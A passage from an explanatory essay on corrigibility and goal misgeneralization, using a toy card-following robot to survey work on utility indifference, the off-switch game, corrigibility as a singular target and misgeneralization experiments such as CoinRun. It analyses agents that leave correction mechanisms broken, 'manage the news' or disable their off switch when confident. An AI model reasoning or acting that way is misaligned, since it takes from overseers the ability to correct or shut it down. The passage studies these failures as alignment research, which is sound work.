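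But the robot also won't sacrifice anything to keep itself correctable. Suppose its card reader has a loose wire, so that it wouldn't notice a new card and would drive to the red object regardless. A repair would take time and lower its chance of reaching red from 0.5 to 0.49. Without the repair, the robot is certain to fail if the card is turned, but the correction becomes 0.5 − 0 = +0.5, which fully compensates for the failure. The robot therefore expects 0.5 without the repair and 0.49 with it, so it leaves the wire loose. Soares and colleagues prove more generally that such an agent won't accept any loss, however small, to preserve its shutdown behaviour.

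They also found that the correction can lead an agent to "manage the news". Suppose the robot reaches red only half the time because a door on the way is shut on half of all days. It could build a device that turns the card blue whenever the door is shut. The card would then stay red only when the door is open, so the robot would always succeed on a red card, and the first term of $f$ would rise to 1. The correction would raise the value of a blue card to 1 as well. The robot's score by its own measure would therefore rise from 0.5 to 1, even though it hadn't opened any doors.

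Soares and colleagues thought this second problem might be fixable if the agent reasoned about what would happen under each option instead of conditioning on the button staying unpressed. Agent C's behavior suggests they were right. It imagines going for the red object on shut-door days too, so the device leaves its expectation at 0.5. But C won't repair the wire either, because it never expects to need to read a new card. Soares and colleagues considered the repair problem harder, since the compensation that causes it is central to the method.

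C also has the problem that it doesn't plan for changes to the card. Even if the card is almost certain to turn blue in a minute, C will spend that minute clearing a path to the red object. In the grid of rocks and diamonds, such an agent might push rocks into the goal area and then have to remove them to make room for diamonds.

How the agent is compensated also matters. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers compensation that matches what the agent would expect once it had already reached the place where people can press the button, but the agent may still take a detour to avoid that place. Armstrong and O'Rourke also note that an agent could delete their correction without expecting to gain or lose anything, so it has no incentive to keep it. They suggest compensating the agent very slightly more, which should make the correction more stable.

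### A smudged card

Suppose there is no switch and the robot can reach either object for certain, but the card is smudged, and red and blue are equally likely. Looking more closely would show the robot which color is on the card but lower its payoff by 0.1. A robot that values reaching the object specified by the card should look, because looking guarantees success and yields 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, while guessing succeeds half the time and yields 0.5 on average. A robot that has already settled on red gains nothing by looking, because by its own standard driving straight to the red object is worth 1. If looking might redirect it to blue, it even has a reason to avoid looking, much as agent A has a reason to guard its card.

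If the robot also has a pen, agent B, which only wants the final card satisfied, could write "red" over the smudge without losing anything and then be certain to succeed. The robot will prefer looking to writing only if it cares about the colour the experimenter meant and treats the card as evidence of it. Writing on the card doesn't change what she meant, so the robot gains nothing by it. Everitt and colleagues call this design direct learning. They show that, under assumptions like those for C, the only reason such an agent has to influence the user's data is to make it more informative. This can still be harmful, because an agent might forcefully interrogate the user. A robot of this kind would also leave the original switch alone. If the experimenter turned the card blue herself, the robot would treat that as evidence of what she wanted, but if it knew the wind had turned the card, it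 would carry on to the red object.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, apply this idea to being switched off. Their robot can carry out a plan right away, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait while a human decides whether to switch it off. It wants what is best for the human but is unsure what that is. Suppose it thinks its plan is worth +1 to her with probability 0.8 and −1 with probability 0.2. Acting right away is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it waits and she decides correctly, it gets the +1 whenever the plan is good and avoids the −1 whenever it is bad, which is worth 0.8. In general, for a plan of unknown value $U$ and a perfectly rational human, waiting beats the best alternative by

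$$\Delta = \min\big\{\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\Pr(U>0),\ \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\Pr(U<0)\big\},$$

which here is 0.2. The human's decision is like a free look at the smudged card. The robot can't lose by it, and it gains whenever the plan might turn out either good or bad.

The main objection is that people make mistakes. If the human decides wrongly with probability $e$, waiting is worth 0.8 − $e$ in this example, so the robot should wait only if $e$ is below 0.2. If the robot were 99% sure that the plan was good, it should wait only if $e$ were below 0.01. A more confident robot therefore disables the switch at a lower rate of human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result in a model where the human signals her preferences and the robot estimates them. If she is fully rational, the robot never disables its switch. If her rationality is limited,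 the robot must be uncertain to leave the switch alone.

One reply is that ignoring a human is sometimes right. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But the car would reason the same way if it were wrong about who was competent. Designers can't fix this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because then it couldn't choose a useful plan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that the human in their model is the robot's only source of information. If it had other sources, the robot might disable the switch, consult them, and decide for itself.

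Soares and colleagues had already raised the deeper problem that the designers may be wrong about how the robot should learn what people want. They imagine an AI that aims to maximize everyone's internal satisfaction but isn't sure what produces it. It would be keen to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people, because it has no doubt that internal satisfaction is the right thing to maximize. Similarly, the card robot could be uncertain about the colour but certain that it should ram the object.

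### Correction as the only goal

In *0. CAST* (2024), Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the more radical proposal that corrigibility should be an agent's only ultimate goal. Corrigibility is Soares and colleagues' word for tolerating or assisting outside correction. Harms calls the proposal "corrigibility as singular target" and makes it because an agent with any other goal has some reason to resist correction for the sake of that goal. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) describes the proposed goal as empowering designated people to guide, correct and control the system.

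A card robot of this kind would go to the red object because that is a way of being under the experimenter's control. It should leave the switch to her, though it might mention that blue would be easier. It should also repair the loose wire, because she can't redirect a robot that can't read its card. The indifferent robot and agent C would not make that repair.

Training might produce a goal close to this one but not quite the same. Harms replies that corrigibility is almost the only useful goal that an agent would not protect from change. An almost corrigible agent should help people make it more corrigible, so successive corrections could bring it closer to the target. But an agent that is almost corrigible in most situations may still resist the one correction it needs. Harms also gives reasons to think that such agents could become less corrigible over time, and he was unsure which tendency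 would be stronger.

Harms has since become more doubtful. Notes added to *0. CAST* say that his attempt to define corrigibility mathematically "failed catastrophically" and that he found a flaw in the comparison with a basin that draws agents in, though he still thinks parts of the proposal are valuable. In *AI Corrigibility Debate*, his former colleague Jeremy Gillen doubts that trying to build such an agent would make a superintelligent AI behave better on an early attempt. When Rob Wiblin interviewed Harms for the 80,000 Hours Podcast in October 2025, essentially no one had tested the proposal empirically.

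*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) keeps the ordinary task but ranks safety goals above it, and offers a proof that the safety goals take priority even when the agent has learned them only approximately. This addresses the worry that the task would outweigh the safety goals. Designers still have to specify those goals correctly, and Soares and colleagues had warned that an agent with a reason to manipulate people would search for methods of manipulation that its designers' definition had missed.

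Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, tries to make almost any goal corrigible without giving up the goal. The agent predicts the reward it would get from each action if it could prevent changes to its goal without losing any reward, and then pursues this predicted reward without looking further ahead. For the card robot, going for red counts as 0.5 even if somebody may turn the card, because the robot predicts the reward as if nobody will. Giving up reward to guard the card could only lower the score. This way of rewarding the robot makes it behave like agent C without needing a false picture of the future.

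Hudson found that such goals led to corrigible behaviour in small grid worlds and in language models. The language-model result is weaker evidence about training, because Hudson gave the models the goal in their prompts. It suggests that a model can act on such a goal when prompted with it, but not that training would instil it.

### Which agent would training reward?

We could try to train for one of these agents by letting the card change during training. Suppose the card starts red, somebody turns it blue with probability 0.4, and the robot can either turn it blue itself without penalty or guard it for a penalty of 0.1. Agent A guards the card and reaches the red object with probability 0.4. Agent B turns the card blue and reaches the blue object with probability 0.9. Agent C does neither and follows whichever card it ends up with. Their success rates depend on which card the experimenters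 use for scoring.

| Card used for scoring | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The card at the start | 0.40 | 0 | 0.30 |
| The card at the end | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| The card as it would have been if the robot had left it alone | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.66 |

Each way of scoring favours a different agent. The last row borrows an idea from Armstrong and O'Rourke, who make the concert robot's reward for serving a drink depend on whether the guest would have had a wristband if the robot had always checked ID. This is easy in a simulation, because the program can decide in advance whether it will turn the card. Outside a simulation, somebody has to work out what the card would have shown. An agent that pursues the goal on this hypothetical card may also ignore a real change that people would not otherwise have made.

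The learning algorithm may matter as well. Everitt and colleagues cite work suggesting that some versions of SARSA, which estimates an action's value from what the agent actually does next, may produce agents like A. Q-learning, which estimates that value as if the agent will next take the action it currently rates best, may instead produce agents like C. But this difference, too, can affect how an agent treats its card only if the card can change while the agent is acting.

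In ordinary goal-conditioned training, each episode has one card, which neither the robot nor anybody else can change. Relabelling swaps the card only after the attempt is over. The three rows of the table therefore refer to the same card, and all three agents drive to the same object. They succeed with probability 0.5 if the card is red and 0.9 if it is blue. The average $J$ that training maximizes is the same for all three, so training never rewards one over another.

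## What does training leave open about how the input is used?

Training doesn't favour any of agents A, B and C over the others when the card can't change. It strongly favours all three over a robot with a stored goal of reaching red, meaning a goal in its weights that it pursues whatever the card names. With three equally likely colours and every object always in the room, such a robot succeeds only a third of the time, like any other that ignores the card. Even a mild attraction to red lowers the success rate. A robot that goes to red regardless of its card in a fraction $q$ of episodes, and follows the card otherwise, has a success rate of $1 - \tfrac{2}{3}q$, so doing this once in thirty episodes lowers the rate by about 0.02.

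Goals and habits that rarely conflict with the card reduce training performance much less, and some don't reduce it at all. A robot with a perfect training record could still misread its card, pursue a second goal alongside the named one, prefer a particular colour when the card is blank, or ignore the card whenever it can guess the colour from the room.

### Anything red

If the red object is the only red thing in every training room, the robot could learn that a red card means "reach the red object" or that it means "reach anything red". A robot that learned the second meaning would drive onto a red rug and stop there. This resembles the maze agent that went to red things instead of doors, except that the card robot makes the mistake only when its card is red.

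*Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey, defines a goal as a compact code, such as the word on the card, paired with a function that measures progress towards the goal. The code gets one meaning from what the function counts as success and another from what the policy makes the agent do in response. Training makes these two meanings agree only in the situations it includes, and no rug was present in those situations.

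A network is more likely to learn some meanings than others. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, and then let them choose between pairs of other objects. Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. Agents that trained on one object and later on another also kept some preference for features of the earlier one. These agents had no goal input, but if the same tendencies hold for agents that do, a robot whose red object was always a cross during training might respond to a red card by driving to a blue cross.

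### Driving past the window

A robot might go to the named object every time but like to drive past the window on the way. The reward $R$ depends only on which object it reaches, so without discounting, the detour doesn't lower the reward. If each step shrinks the reward by 1%, a two-step detour lowers that episode's reward by about 2%. If only one room in ten has a window, the average loss is 0.2%. Training rarely finds the best policy, so it may never correct a loss this small. If the robot uses the window only to choose between equally short routes, its preference doesn't affect the reward, so training doesn't discourage it.

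### Blank cards

The robot was trained on red, blue and green cards, so its response to a blank one was never scored. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found in eight datasets of images and text that a network's output often drifts towards a constant as inputs become less familiar. This constant tends to be close to the best answer the network could give without seeing any input. They attribute the drift to unfamiliar inputs producing weaker signals in the later layers, which gives constants in the weights more influence on the output. They also found exceptions, such as images altered to fool the network.

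If the card robot works like this, its default depends on its training. For example, if half its training cards were red, its network might give red a probability of 0.5 when the card is blank. A robot that acts on the most probable colour would then go to the red object every time the card was blank, and it would look as though it wanted red by default.

The reward also affects which policy is best without a card. Under $R$, reaching the wrong object and staying put both earn 0, so it is better to guess. If the wrong object earned −4, a guess would earn $\tfrac{1}{3} - \tfrac{8}{3} = -\tfrac{7}{3}$ on average, and the best policy without a card would be to stay put. Kang and colleagues used rewards of 1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining to get image classifiers to abstain on unfamiliar images.

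However, a blank card makes only part of the robot's input unfamiliar. The camera image is still ordinary, and the robot may act on what it sees in the room instead.

### When the room gives the goal away

If the experimenters put the named object nearest to the robot in 95% of rooms, a robot that always goes to the nearest object scores 0.95. Learning to read the card would raise its score by only 0.05. If the named object is nearest in every room, reading the card doesn't raise the score at all, and a robot with a broken card reader can score perfectly.

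Conditional entropy measures how much the card adds to the room:

$$H(G \mid S) = -\sum_s p(s) \sum_g p(g \mid s) \log_2 p(g \mid s).$$

This is the average uncertainty about the goal $G$, in bits, for someone who has seen the scene $S$ but not the card. The values below assume that when the named object is not the nearest, it is equally likely to be either of the other two.

| How often the named object is nearest | Score for going to the nearest | Gain from reading the card | $H(G \mid S)$ in bits |
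|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.58 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, use this quantity as a limit on how much a robot can learn from its instructions. Given the scene, the instruction and the action can share at most $H(G \mid S)$ bits of information. They argue that this limit is close to zero in much of the robot training data, because a human operator usually repeats one task in a fixed scene. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) points out that if a drawer is visible, for example, the instruction is probably to open or close it. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, found that four of the five robot models they tested relied less on the instruction than on vision when the scene revealed the goal.

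Training on a wide variety of goals doesn't prevent this if each goal has its own kind of scene. Suppose one laboratory has wooden floors and uses only red cards, while another has carpets and uses only blue ones. Half the cards in the combined data are red and half are blue, but the colour can always be predicted from the floor, so $H(G \mid S)$ is still 0. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) attributes shortcuts in robot models to this combination of little diversity within each sub-dataset and large differences between them.

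Even when the room doesn't reveal the goal, the card may not matter for the robot's next move. If all three objects are behind the same door, the robot should go to that door first, whatever colour is on the card. Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026), in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, studied this problem in relabelling, where the goal is a state that the agent reached later. A state far in the future gives little information about the action, since many different actions could have led there. For instance, a robot arm can put three objects in their places in six different orders and reach the same arrangement. Zhou and colleagues prove that, given the current state, the information a later state gives about the action never increases as that state gets further away in time.

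They also found that policies trained to imitate actions relabelled with distant goals became worse at reaching nearby goals, and that changes in the goal input had less influence on what these policies did. The effect was milder with reinforcement learning, where estimates of future reward also push the policy to treat goals differently. A robot may therefore learn to neglect its card where the card adds nothing, and continue to neglect it where the card matters.

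### How many revealing rooms are enough?

When the named object is the nearest in 95% of rooms, the other 5% distinguish a robot that reads its card from one that follows the proxy "go to the nearest object". In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) asked when such a minority is enough to remove a proxy. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1, that $\alpha$ is the share of distinguishing situations, and that training may stop once the average score is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. They prove that if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, at least one policy that pursues the proxy perfectly scores well enough for training to stop there.

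A robot that always goes to the nearest object has a loss of exactly $\alpha$, so if both numbers are 0.05, training may stop before the robot has learned to read. If the named object is later the nearest in only 10% of rooms, that robot's success rate falls to 0.1. The theorem shows that this can happen but not how likely it is, because it includes no assumption about which acceptable policies a learning algorithm tends to find.

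Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose replacing the average. A policy's regret in a situation is the best achievable score minus the policy's own score. Training then looks for

$$\min_\pi \max_\Lambda\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \Lambda}\big[\text{regret}(\pi, x)\big],$$

where an adversary chooses $\Lambda$, the distribution of situations, to make the policy look as bad as possible. For the card robot, a situation $x$ is a room plus a card. Against a robot that goes to the nearest object, the adversary chooses only rooms where the named object is further away, and the robot's regret is 1, however rare those rooms originally were. A robot that follows its card has a regret of 0 everywhere. So any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum has an average regret of at most $\varepsilon$ for every mixture of these rooms and cards, including whichever mixture it meets after training.

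In practice, the adversary is another imperfect algorithm. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three grid worlds. One was a maze where the cheese is usually in one corner, so an agent can learn to go to the corner instead of the cheese. With ordinary training, agents pursued the proxy unless levels that distinguish it from the goal made up at least about 10% of training in two of the worlds and about 1% in the third. Training based on regret generally needed fewer of these levels. The most successful version worked at every positive share they tried, down to one level in 100,000, but it could calculate the best achievable score exactly. When the same algorithm had to estimate that score from experience, it did worse than ordinary training in the most complicated world.

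To use the method, someone must also be able to create the distinguishing situations and score them correctly. If the named object is always the nearest one in the existing rooms, replaying those rooms more often won't help. In a simulation, the experimenters can draw the card independently of the room, which brings $H(G \mid S)$ back to 1.58 bits. This is harder with recordings of human operators, because nobody recorded what to do in the same scene with a different instruction.

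Minimax regret also leaves open some of the other things that average success leaves open. If the reward ignores detours, the robot that likes windows has zero regret in every room. And regret on a blank card is undefined until someone decides what the robot should do with one.

### Which robot would training find?

The 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues gives several arguments about which of the remaining candidates training is likely to produce. One is unidentifiability, which means that the training data usually fit many objectives, most of which differ from the base objective on other inputs. If each of the three colour words had two meanings that fit the training data, a robot that learned the words separately could end up with any of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, only one of which is entirely right. If the robot used one rule for all three words, there would be only two possibilities.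 But we can't work out how probable each objective is by counting them, because a learning algorithm can be strongly biased towards some of them, as Brown and Young's agents were towards shapes.

Hubinger and colleagues add that an agent may learn the wrong objective even when the data contain enough information to rule it out. In their example, pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the agent's reward depends on the lamp. The delay is enough to show this, but an agent that wants to press buttons behaves just like one that wants light, and training selects agents by their behaviour.

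Training on varied cards selects against stored goals that compete with the card, but not against a stored goal that the card helps the robot achieve. Suppose a bell rings whenever the robot reaches the object named on its card. The robot's only goal may be to hear the bell, and it may use the card to predict where the bell will ring. This goal is stored in its weights and is the same in every episode, yet the robot reads each card and goes to the right object every time. If somebody later installs a button that rings the bell, the robot will go to the button instead.

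Another argument is that with proxies, training determines in advance what usually leads to success, so the agent doesn't have to work it out each time. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to evolution, which made stubbing a toe painful. A child avoids it because it hurts, without having to infer that an injury might slightly reduce its chance of having children twenty years later.

A proxy is worth storing only if it helps reliably. Reaching red helps with one card in three, but opening doors and getting a clear view of the room help with every card. Varied goals therefore make the robot less likely to store a goal of reaching red and more likely to value things that are useful for all its tasks. Opening doors may begin as an instrumental goal. But a robot that likes open doors for their own sake would do about as well in training, and it might keep opening them when no task required it.

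The paper's argument from description length gives more support to the pointer objective. Learning algorithms tend to be biased towards simple solutions, and an agent that can read part of its objective from its surroundings doesn't need to store that part. For the card robot, one rule that matches the card to the camera image can replace separate rules for red, blue and green, and it would replace a thousand rules if there were a thousand colours.

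However, this only supports reading what is on the card. For everything else, simplicity may favour a cruder objective, such as "anything red", which doesn't require the robot to distinguish objects from rugs. Hubinger and colleagues point out that learning the objective from the input takes computation while the agent runs, so pressure for speed discourages reading the card. In rooms where the named object is almost always the nearest, going to the nearest object is both simpler and faster than reading the card.

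The order of learning could make this worse. Training adjusts a network in small steps, each of which has to improve the network as it currently is. Reading a colour doesn't help the robot until it can drive to an object. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that agents may therefore become good at pursuing a proxy before they learn the objective itself. In the 95% example, a robot that has learned to drive to the nearest object already succeeds in 19 episodes out of 20, so reading the colour would improve its result in only the remaining one.

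Training against an adversary could supply more such reasons, but Hubinger and colleagues warn that the number of competing objectives grows exponentially with the complexity of the right one. If the right objective takes 20 bits to write down, about a million others are shorter, and training must include situations that rule out every one it might find more easily.

### What no card mentions

Let $N$ be everything the experimenter wants in an episode and $C$ what she writes on the card. If $N$ determines $C$, the card leaves open

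$$H(N \mid C) = H(N) - H(C).$$

For example, she might want any of the three colours, a touch or a photograph, and a route over the rug or around it. If these choices are independent and the options are equally likely, the 12 possible combinations amount to 3.58 bits. The card specifies the colour, which accounts for 1.58 bits, and leaves the other 2 bits open.

She could write a longer instruction, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention natural-language descriptions as another possible way to steer agents towards the right goal. But she can't list everything she would mind. "Photograph the red object without crossing the rug" doesn't mention the vase, the cat or her foot.

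The robot's weights have to supply the missing preferences, and people want some of them. If nobody ever wants a broken vase, the card doesn't need to mention vases, but the robot must already have learned to avoid them. It then has a second goal that it pursues alongside the one on the card, just like the robot that drives past windows. People may even want this second goal to take priority. If the robot could reach the red object only by going through the vase, many experimenters would rather it stopped.

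The reward $R$ does nothing to produce such a preference, because it doesn't depend on what the robot hits on the way. A robot that steers around the vase and one that drives through it can both have a perfect record.

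## Do small trained agents carry goals that their input did not name?

Experimenters train a small agent in situations where two goals call for the same behaviour, so even a perfect training record can't show which goal it learned. They then move it to situations where the goals call for different behaviour. If the agent skilfully pursues a goal other than the one it was trained for, this is called goal misgeneralization. One maze agent, for example, went to red objects instead of doors.

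### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reported what they describe as the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. Their main experiments used agents that played simple video games from the pixels on the screen and had no goal input. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and earns a reward for getting past enemies and obstacles to a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to a random place, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level, dodging obstacles as well as before.

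They then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failures, and doing it in more levels reduced them further. This roughly agrees with the grid worlds of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, where ordinary training needed about 1% to 10% of such levels. A milder kind of variety helped less in a maze game, where the agent had learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner. Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around that corner. As they enlarged the region, the agent got better at finding cheese elsewhere in the maze, but it kept using the location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

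Even the CoinRun agent trained without any misplaced coins was somewhat drawn to coins. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it, and their agent missed it less often.

It is also hard to say what the agent was pursuing instead. The training method uses an actor, which picks the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent went through and kept moving right all 114 times it got there. If the actor had been pursuing what the critic rated highly, the agent would have stopped at the wall. Training on a single reward had therefore produced two different proxies for the coin, "move right" in the actor and "be at the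 wall" in the critic.

A third game tested a goal that is useful only as a means to another. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. At test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying.

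For a goal-conditioned agent, the keys are a more worrying case than the coin, because varied cards don't select against collecting keys if every card's object is behind a locked door. (Whether such an agent values keys for themselves or overestimates how many it will need is a separate question, which counting keys can't settle.)

### When does a failure count as a goal?

To separate pursuit of a wrong goal from plain malfunction, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path $\tau$ that an agent takes. The first treats it as goal-directed and averages over the rewards $R$ it might be pursuing:

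$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R),$$

where $\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$ is the prior probability of each reward. The second, $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$, averages in the same way over "devices", policies that map situations to moves without optimizing anything. The agent has misgeneralized its goal if it earns little reward and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is, on average, larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$.

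They calculated both quantities in a small grid world. When they moved the goal cell and the policy went skilfully to the old one, $-\log p_{\text{agt}}$ was 14.1 and $-\log p_{\text{dev}}$ was 30, so the path was millions of times more probable for an agent than for a device. When they moved the starting cell and the policy got stuck, the values were 72 and 69, which slightly favours a device.

The comparison depends on which goals and devices are included and the prior probability of each. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that useful priors are hard to define and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. The comparison also uses only the agent's path, so a high $p_{\text{agt}}$ is evidence of a behavioural objective, not of a search inside the network. Langosco and colleagues say explicitly that their work doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimization.

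### Goals with a name and goals without one

Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023), in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, studied agents in a simple environment where the goal input could specify only some of the goals the agents could pursue. The agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and the researchers often could not explain why an agent chose one over another.

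The card robot would be in this position if its cards named colours but the objects also differed in shape. Suppose each training room has only one red object, which is sometimes a ball and sometimes a box. After training, the robot is given a red card and enters a room with a red ball and a red box. The card fits both objects, and the robot never had to choose between them in training. Suppose it goes to the ball in 70% of such rooms and to the box in 30%.

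The robot may choose at random each time, with a bias towards balls. Dorn and colleagues investigate a different explanation, which they call implicit goal conditioning, in which subtle features of the environment determine which goal the agent pursues. For example, the robot might go to the ball whenever it starts near a wall, and to the box otherwise. The experimenter could distinguish these explanations by running the robot twice in each room from the same starting position. Its two choices would agree in 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of rooms if it chooses at random, and in every room if its choice depends only on whether it starts near a wall.

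In the second case, the robot's policy still has the form $\pi(a \mid s, g)$, but the robot uses the situation $s$ both to locate things and to complete its goal. It acts on the pair $(g, h(s))$, where $h(s)$ is some feature of the situation, and the experimenter chose only $g$. She could unknowingly change what the robot pursues by moving its starting position.

The weights would then contain a rule for getting part of the goal from the wall, much as a pointer objective gets the goal from the card. That part would be neither stored in the weights as a goal of reaching balls nor supplied by the card. Training rewarded the robot for using the card but never scored its choice between a ball and a box of the same colour.

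The hypothesis that features of the scene decide the robot's choices is true by definition for any policy without randomness, because something in the input must determine each choice. It is informative only if a few features, found by studying some rooms, predict what the robot will do in others. Dorn and colleagues present implicit conditioning as an attempt at an explanation. They also found many choices inexplicable, which is a reason not to assume that such features exist in every case.

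Even without an explanation, the mixture that Dorn and colleagues found fits poorly with two simple accounts of an agent's goals. If the goals all came from the explicit input, the agent shouldn't consistently pursue things the input can't express, unless something else in the situation substitutes for the missing words. But an agent with one dominant stored goal shouldn't switch between several. The result fits better with Quintin Pope's suggestion that trained systems have a range of possible goals which different situations activate, although a mixture in one simple environment is weak support for such a general claim.

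### Would a fuller instruction help?

If the problem is that the input can't express enough, one remedy is a richer input. *Addressing Goal Misgeneralization with Natural Language Interfaces* (2023), a University of Amsterdam master's thesis, tries this, using BabyAI among other things and instructions such as "go to the key". Unlike a card that names only a colour, an instruction in words can specify both colour and shape.

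But whether the extra words help depends on what training taught the agent about them. In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line. When they then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 episodes, leaving out mazes where the red line blocked the way to the gem. If they had also given it the instruction "go to the line" in every training episode, the agent could have earned the same reward by ignoring the instruction, as an agent can in BabyAI's GoToRedBall level, or by learning that "line" means anything yellow.

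The words start to help the agent distinguish color from shape when they vary independently. If some episodes ask for a yellow gem when a yellow line is also in view, and others ask for a red line when a yellow line is also in view, an agent that treats "line" as "yellow" will fail. A language model trained on other text might also provide this distinction in advance, if the agent has learned to connect it to what it sees.

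### What an earlier goal leaves behind

An agent can also acquire a goal from an earlier stage of training. Brown and Young trained agents that had no goal input, some on one object and others on one object and then another. Each agent sees an image of an eight-by-eight maze containing an object. The object is a cross, plus, diamond or ring in black, red or blue, for 12 possible objects. The agent gains 1 for reaching the object and loses 0.1 for every other step.

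Brown and Young trained one agent on each of the 12 objects. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy further on a different red or black object, which gave them 108 agents in all. Each stage of training lasted 3 million steps. To test an agent, they put it in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, if either. They ran 100 episodes for each of the 276 pairings of 24 objects, including green ones and two shapes that no agent had trained on.

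Training had rewarded the agents for reaching one object at a time, so their choices in these pairings could have been a jumble. Brown and Young tested for consistency by giving each object $A$ a score $v_A$, such that

$$\Pr(A \text{ rather than } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(v_A - v_B)}}.$$

This is a demanding condition, because 24 scores have to account for 276 pairings. For example, if an agent prefers crosses to diamonds at odds of 4 to 1, and diamonds to rings at 2 to 1, it has to prefer crosses to rings at 8 to 1. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of each agent's pairings and used them to predict the rest. Leaving out near-ties, they correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.7% of these. This figure covers 298 agents, including another 190 that had trained with distractors, objects that earn no reward, in at least some of their mazes.

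The agents had fairly consistent preferences among objects they were never trained to compare. These preferences aren't necessarily goals in any strong sense, because a network that simply reacts more strongly to some shapes could produce the same ranking. The scores combine what an agent pursues with how easily it can tell one thing from another. Black, for instance, had the weakest influence on what the agents pursued, and it was also the colour of the maze walls.

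The agents' preferences also vary with the training object. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to other red things, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and had only a weak preference for diamonds. The agents generally favoured shape over colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues' agent did with the yellow gem. Brown and Young attribute their result to the kind of network they used, so we shouldn't expect every agent to favour shape.

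Agents trained on one goal and then another generally pursued the second but kept strong preferences from the first. For example, one agent was trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross. Afterwards, it pursued crosses, but it also strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, which it had not been rewarded for during the second stage.

When the two goals had a feature in common, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and taught it less about the new feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on a red cross. In some of these cases, performance didn't drop when the goal changed, because the agent already tended to go to the new object.

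Brown and Young explain these effects with a small model. If all features are treated as equally noticeable, an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape. Training on an object raises both values by the same amount until their sum reaches a target, here 1. An agent that starts from zero and trains on a red cross ends up with 0.5 for red and 0.5 for crosses. If it trains on a red diamond first, red is already worth 0.5 when training on the red cross begins, so red and cross split the remaining 0.5 and gain 0.25 each.

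| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

This simplified version reproduces the main findings. The blue diamond keeps its value, the shared colour gains value at the expense of the new shape, and the order of the stages matters when the goals share a feature. The full model adds differences between features and lets training on one feature affect the value of another. Fitted to all 298 agents, it correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of pairings, excluding near-ties. Using only the most recent goal lowered this to 77.3%, so the earlier stage matters. Using both stages but ignoring their order gave 87.1%, so order accounts for little of the overall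 variation.

These results come from one type of network, one learning algorithm and one kind of maze. Brown and Young also trained each agent only once, so an individual result, such as the one for the blue diamond, might have been different with another random start. The averages over many agents are more reliable.

### From these agents to the card robot

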